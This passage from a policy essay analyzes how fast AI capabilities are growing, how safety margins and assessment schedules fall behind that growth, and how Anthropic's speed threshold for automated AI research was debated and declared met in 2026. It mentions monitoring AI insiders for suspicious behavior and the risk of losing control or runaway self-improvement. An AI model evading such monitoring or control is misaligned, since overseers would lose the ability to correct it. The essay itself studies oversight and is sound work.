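By this calculation, a threefold margin and a six-month interval between assessments would have kept a company safe under the old trend, but at today's pace they would leave it exposed for several months.

The time needed to prepare safeguards can matter even more than the interval between assessments. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. Even if r were only two years, capability would grow nearly 400-fold at today's pace before the safeguards were ready. A margin that large is impractical, so a company has to start preparing its slowest safeguards long before any test shows they are needed.

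A company can also stop the growth by suspending development and use of its models. If it did this as soon as an assessment found a problem, capability would not grow during the three months spent installing safeguards, and the growth in the main example would fall from 7× to 3.8×. Such a pause fits the downstream view, because the result of a model test triggers it. But it only protects people from that company's own models, and the company would have to keep researchers from continuing the work with an older model.

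### Where the calculation is weakest

Time horizon is only an indirect measure of danger, so a model with seven times the horizon isn't seven times as likely to help someone make a pathogen. The measure is probably more useful for assessing hacking risk, because hacking tasks resemble METR's software problems. Models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

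Performance on real work may also be improving more slowly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's measurements of AI on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons OpenAI measured also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If danger depends on handling messy real-world projects, the sevenfold figure may overstate the growth in ten months, although a criminal can choose the tasks that AI does well.

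Doublings of an AI system's time horizon aren't equally significant at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. A rapid rise within the 2-to-30-minute range could therefore look more alarming than it was.

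The doubling time is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Within that range, growth over ten months would be roughly 6- to 8-fold. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A company could therefore misjudge how close its models are to a dangerous level even if it correctly estimates how fast they are approaching it.

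The formula also assumes smooth growth, but capability may come in jumps. dprkay replotted the scores in METR's report and found that they fit a sudden jump with Claude Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Mythos Preview also improved suddenly on the Firefox test, which is closer to an actual danger. If one new model can double capability at once, the margin in the main example has to be 14× instead of 7×. Testing more often doesn't remove that extra factor, because the jump happens between one model and the next.

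### Wider margins, constant testing and forecasts

Defenders of the downstream view can respond to this arithmetic with a wider margin, as long as the action level stays above what ordinary models can do. Suppose the danger becomes real at a horizon of 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. A sevenfold margin puts the action level at 23 hours, and a 47-fold margin puts it at 3.4 hours. Public models have passed both. At 3.4 hours, nearly every new model would trigger the full safeguards, and companies would be under pressure to treat the warning as a formality.

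A wider margin also fails if progress speeds up after the company has chosen it. At a doubling time of 1.8 months, capability would use up a sevenfold margin in five months, a month before the next six-monthly assessment began. The company would have to keep measuring its rate of progress to ensure the margin stayed wide enough. Supporters of the downstream view can accept this, but they can't treat the rate as irrelevant.

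Constant testing would reduce the interval between assessments almost to zero. A company could run automated tests on every new version of a model and order a full assessment whenever the scores rose sharply. Outside evaluators could watch the results as they came in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

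Constant testing works best where tests are quick and automatic. It helps much less in biology, which depends on slower trials, and it doesn't shorten the time needed to install safeguards. In the main example, capability would more than double before the company was ready, even with no interval between assessments. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

AI could help by speeding up evaluators as well as researchers. So far it seems better at taking tests than at designing them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, its staff considered none of the designs useful. If this continues, companies will find it easier to produce new models than good tests for them.

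If a company forecasts that a dangerous capability will arrive in nine months, it can start on the safeguards now and have them ready in time. This works if the trend continues, or if the company errs on the side of preparing too early. Forecasts are least reliable when progress changes speed, which is when the company most needs the warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in September that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead.

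A forecast can also be about right for the year as a whole but badly wrong about when during the year the growth happens. When the best measured horizon was about five hours, with Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. More than half of the doublings Cotra expected by the end of the year had already happened. A company that had spaced its safeguards evenly over the year would have been months behind by February, unless it treated the missed forecast as a reason to reassess its models immediately.

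## Thresholds on the speed of AI research

Assessment schedules and forecasts both depend on how fast capability is growing, so a company could take precautions when the growth rate itself passes a set level. People who hold the downstream view think such a speed threshold is unnecessary. Anthropic's policy includes one as part of its threshold for automated R&D, and that speed threshold was seriously tested in 2026.

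### Two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold

The threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, applies it to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly disrupt the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company assesses only AI research, partly because the other fields are harder to assess.

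One way to cross the threshold is full substitution. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other way is doubled progress, which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without such help.
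2. Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
3. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The full-substitution test measures what models can do, so it resembles an ordinary capability threshold. The doubled-progress test measures the company's pace, and the first condition sets the bar:

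pace needed = 2 × whichever is higher: the pace expected without AI, or the fastest earlier pace

The earlier pace must have lasted for at least three generations of models, so one unusual leap doesn't raise the bar.

Suppose a company's fastest sustained pace before AI began to help was 14 points a year on some capability index. A chip shortage would now slow it to 8 points a year without AI tools, but with them it maintains 16. AI has doubled the company's current pace, but 16 is far below the 28 points a year that the rule requires. Anthropic decided in its July revision that such cases would not count, because slowdowns from other causes might keep offsetting the help from AI.

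That is reasonable for a rule meant to detect runaway acceleration, but the company could go from well below the threshold to reaching it without discovering anything new. If the chip shortage ended and AI still doubled the pace, progress would jump from 16 points a year to 28, which is the threshold.

Anthropic also distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. Cotra estimates that progress at the current pace takes four to nine times as much effective research labor as before, so staff could work several times as fast before the company crossed the threshold.

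### Rewriting the rule

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024. In March 2025, the company split it into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then changed how it applied this threshold in April and again in July. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

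In his commentary on the August risk report, Mowshowitz writes that he takes such thresholds seriously but no longer literally. He expects the company to change or find a way to ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model is obviously risky but technically hasn't. He accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when they are about to cross a threshold.

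Thresholds for particular risk domains have the same problem. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, the company acknowledged that its models might give some threat actors significant uplift, but found that they did not meet the new threshold, though they might well have met the old one. Anthropic said it made the change to match the threat more closely, and that may be right. But frequent rewriting is hardly a reason to prefer domain thresholds to speed thresholds.

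### Acceleration before full automation

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated R&D was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, so the evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found significant problems with the survey and the argument.

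The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

Five employees initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic asked them why. It concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the original question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but pointed out that people may feel pushed toward reassuring answers if a company questions only those who gave worrying ones.

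METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it, a problem that a better survey would not have fixed. For example, AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results, while people chose the overall direction. A test of full substitution would miss this case, just as it would miss the obedient accelerator.

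METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, during months of public use, that anyone had automated a dangerous field of research with the model. For the future, it recommended watching earlier signs, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on the various inputs to AI R&D.

METR also questioned using AI research as an early proxy for automation in other fields. It thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted Anthropic to argue for it with evidence. If AI could automate weapons research before it could automate AI research, a threshold based on the pace of AI progress would give no warning.

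### A factor of 1.97

By August, Anthropic said it saw signs that its models were getting faster at automated research, though it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's public finding that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speedup in 2025, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

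The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

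The company's duties depended on the difference between an acceleration of 1.97 and one of 2, which is far too small to measure. If effective compute normally grew 9-fold a year, it would grow about 76-fold at an acceleration of 1.97 and 81-fold at 2. Nobody can estimate algorithmic progress precisely enough to tell these apart.

In its November review, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed the threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. According to Zinner, most of the researchers working on the question at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by that date. The day after METR published a separate estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold by the fall.

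A single threshold at 2 makes a small disagreement matter a great deal. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions at each. For example, a threshold at 1.5 would probably have avoided the argument over 1.97, although similar arguments would eventually have arisen over values just below 1.5, such as 1.48.

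### Three filings in two weeks

Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met in documents for its stock-market listing. Zinner compared successive versions of the relevant passage, which changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Development |
|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" |
| November 2 | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
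| November 5 | METR publishes its findings |
| November 9 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 states that the company does not think this model meets the threshold, but that it is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are consistent because the system card was about one model, while the filing was about where the company expected its research to go. The filing could rely on an expectation only because the policy says "observe or expect". Anthropic explained to investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it. If the rule had required an observed doubling, Anthropic would have had to wait for more finished models.

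A threshold that a company can meet by expecting acceleration is therefore more useful as a warning, but harder for outsiders to check. METR could examine Anthropic's records of past acceleration, but the November decision rested on forecasts, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models. The company did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

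The admission added on November 2 is evidence both for and against speed thresholds. Anthropic missed an acceleration while it was happening, even with full access to its own data, so a regulator with less access could easily miss one too. But a company that doesn't notice it has sped up can also fail to notice that its assessments are outdated, and it is unlikely to catch this unless it tries to measure its pace.

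Anthropic disclosed the decision in an amendment to its prospectus while it was preparing to sell shares. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public might not have learned of the decision so soon without the planned sale. A developer with no plans to list its stock would have no prospectus in which to disclose such a decision.

### What Anthropic has to do now

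Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's policy sets out several projects for this stage:

- ambitious security research to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behavior by human or AI insiders, and training that departs from Claude's constitution
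- systematic assessments of Claude's behavior that draw on interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings)
- an internal team that is better at finding ways around Claude's safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programs combined
- risk reports on these projects, with at least one outside reviewer

The recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding than these plans. Under them, a developer at this stage should be able to argue strongly that using the developer's products or stealing its models would not make even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic uses the recommendations in its planning but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because less careful competitors might pull ahead if it stopped.

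Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments of that kind and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs. Anthropic says it might pause in other circumstances too, but has not promised to.

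Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold for automated R&D. In November, the company concluded that its overall pace had crossed the threshold, but not that any particular model had, so it is unclear whether this triggers the promises to delay. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

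The same vagueness would be a serious defect in a law. Anthropic's trigger took effect, possibly a few months late, and led mostly to plans that the company could have carried out anyway.

### Proposals for governments

Lawmakers and researchers have suggested giving governments a larger role. The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it would let the US government limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal called for governments to measure self-improvement. Any limit on speed needs this measurement to work, though measurement alone would not slow companies down.

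Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress propose if-then pacing, in which a slowdown would depend on conditions set beforehand. This leaves companies free to continue while the evidence of danger is weak, and makes it harder for them to argue, once a condition is met, that they never meant it to trigger a slowdown. Anthropic's experience suggests that the planned response needs as much detail as the conditions.

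The comprehension audits proposed by Bodkin and colleagues would limit speed without measuring it, because research that the staff couldn't explain would delay any work that depended on it. A company could double its pace and still pass if its staff could explain the research. The audits address one reason why speed is dangerous, which makes them easier to justify than a numerical limit. But they would do nothing about a lack of vaccines, since researchers can fully understand a model that the rest of the world isn't ready for.

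Anthropic has proposed three measurements that companies could publish: how much of AI R&D is led by AI, how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do, and how the company divides its computing power. These would help outsiders judge the causes of acceleration and the company's control over it, but none of them measures the pace itself.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers were split on whether regulatory "red lines" were a good idea, but almost all favored measures based on transparency. The sample was small, and opinions may have changed since the interviews, which took place more than a year before METR's findings on Anthropic. The preference for transparency fits what happened in 2026, when outsiders knew too little to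 tell whether Anthropic had crossed even the line it set for itself.

### Measuring the pace and its causes

Supporters of the downstream view have good reasons to doubt that regulators could enforce a limit on speed. Suppose a law allowed progress of up to 20 points a year. Anthropic's models would exceed that limit on the company's own index, where they have recently improved by about 29 points a year, but the best public models would be within it on Epoch AI's index, where they have improved by 14. Companies would therefore argue over which index to use, and a company that controlled the tests could choose ones that made its progress look slow.

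Delay is another problem. Epoch's score for Claude Fable 5 had a margin of error of about 3.25 points in either direction. If progress sped up from 14 points a year to 28, the extra gain would take this long to exceed that margin:

3.25 ÷ (28 − 14) × 12 months ≈ 2.8 months

By then the index would have risen by 6.5 points, which used to take more than five months. In practice the delay would be longer, because evaluators need several models to establish a trend, and each model reflects research done months earlier.

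It is harder still to establish how much of the acceleration AI has caused. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it at Anthropic, while Tadepalli put the figure below half. The answer matters because Anthropic's first condition compares progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. If the overall pace has doubled, then:

acceleration due to AI = 2 ÷ (2 − AI's share of the speedup)

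| AI's share of the speedup | Pace without AI, compared with before | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.2× | 1.67× |
| 50% | 1.5× | 1.33× |

Read strictly, the condition requires AI to cause all of a doubling. At METR's figure of 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI alone had doubled it. But the second condition requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests that Anthropic intended a looser test. Readers could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the company had met its threshold.

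These objections are strong against a speed threshold that triggers fines or shutdowns, but much weaker against one that only affects how often companies run their other assessments. A test result becomes outdated just as quickly whether the company sped up because of AI, new chips or more hiring, so a rule about testing could ignore the cause. Precision also matters less, because a company that overestimates its speed will test too often, which is expensive but unlikely to hurt anyone.

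### A trigger that names no harm

A biological assessment can show a company what to guard against, and the company can then block certain requests or restrict who uses the model. A doubled rate of progress gives much less guidance, because the extra capability might be in virology, translation or web design. This is probably the best argument against using a speed threshold alone, and it helps explain why Anthropic's plans for this stage are so general.

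The doubled-progress test might not have applied to Claude Mythos Preview, for example, because the model's general gains came mainly from human researchers. A company that relied on that test, without the cyber assessment that led Anthropic to restrict the model, could have released it to the public.

A speed threshold therefore can't replace domain assessments. METR's November review supports this, because METR believed that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by July but that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, and it had to look at more than speed to conclude that the risk was low.

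But the objection doesn't account for the harm of having too little time. In the earlier vaccine example, a measure of speed would have shown that the vaccine was likely to be late, but only when combined with a virology test showing that the world needed a vaccine.

### When to run the other tests

A measure of speed is most useful for deciding how often to run domain assessments. It might seem that a company whose progress doubles should test twice as often, but that isn't enough, because testing and installing safeguards take as long as before. If I is the usual interval between assessments, e the time for testing, r the time to install safeguards and s the speedup, the interval that keeps the company within its existing safety margin is:

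new interval = (I + e + r) ÷ s − (e + r)

In the main example from the discussion of safety margins, these times were six months, one month and three months, and the company needed a sevenfold margin. Keeping that margin would require these intervals:

| Further speedup | Longest safe interval between assessments |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 1.3× | 3.7 months |
| 1.5× | 2.7 months |
| 2× | 1 month |
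| 2.5× | None (constant testing) |
| 3× | Not possible, even with constant testing |

The numbers depend on the example, and real capabilities don't grow this smoothly. But the pattern would be similar for any company that needs months to install safeguards.

Even the test intervals in the middle of the table could be hard to meet. Anthropic used to schedule comprehensive assessments every three months, but changed this to six months in 2024 because such frequent testing took time away from more thorough tests and better methods. In this example, a further speedup of about 1.4 times would require three-month intervals again. This is a good reason to set the first trigger well below 2, while a company still has time to hire evaluators and automate the tests that it can.

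Someone who holds the downstream view can accept all of this up to a 2.5-fold speedup in this example, because the company would still be testing its models for particular dangers and the speed of research would only determine how often. Beyond that, no testing schedule is frequent enough. The company would have to prepare safeguards before tests showed they were needed, widen its safety margin or slow its research. A rule that required it to slow down would regulate the research as well as its products.
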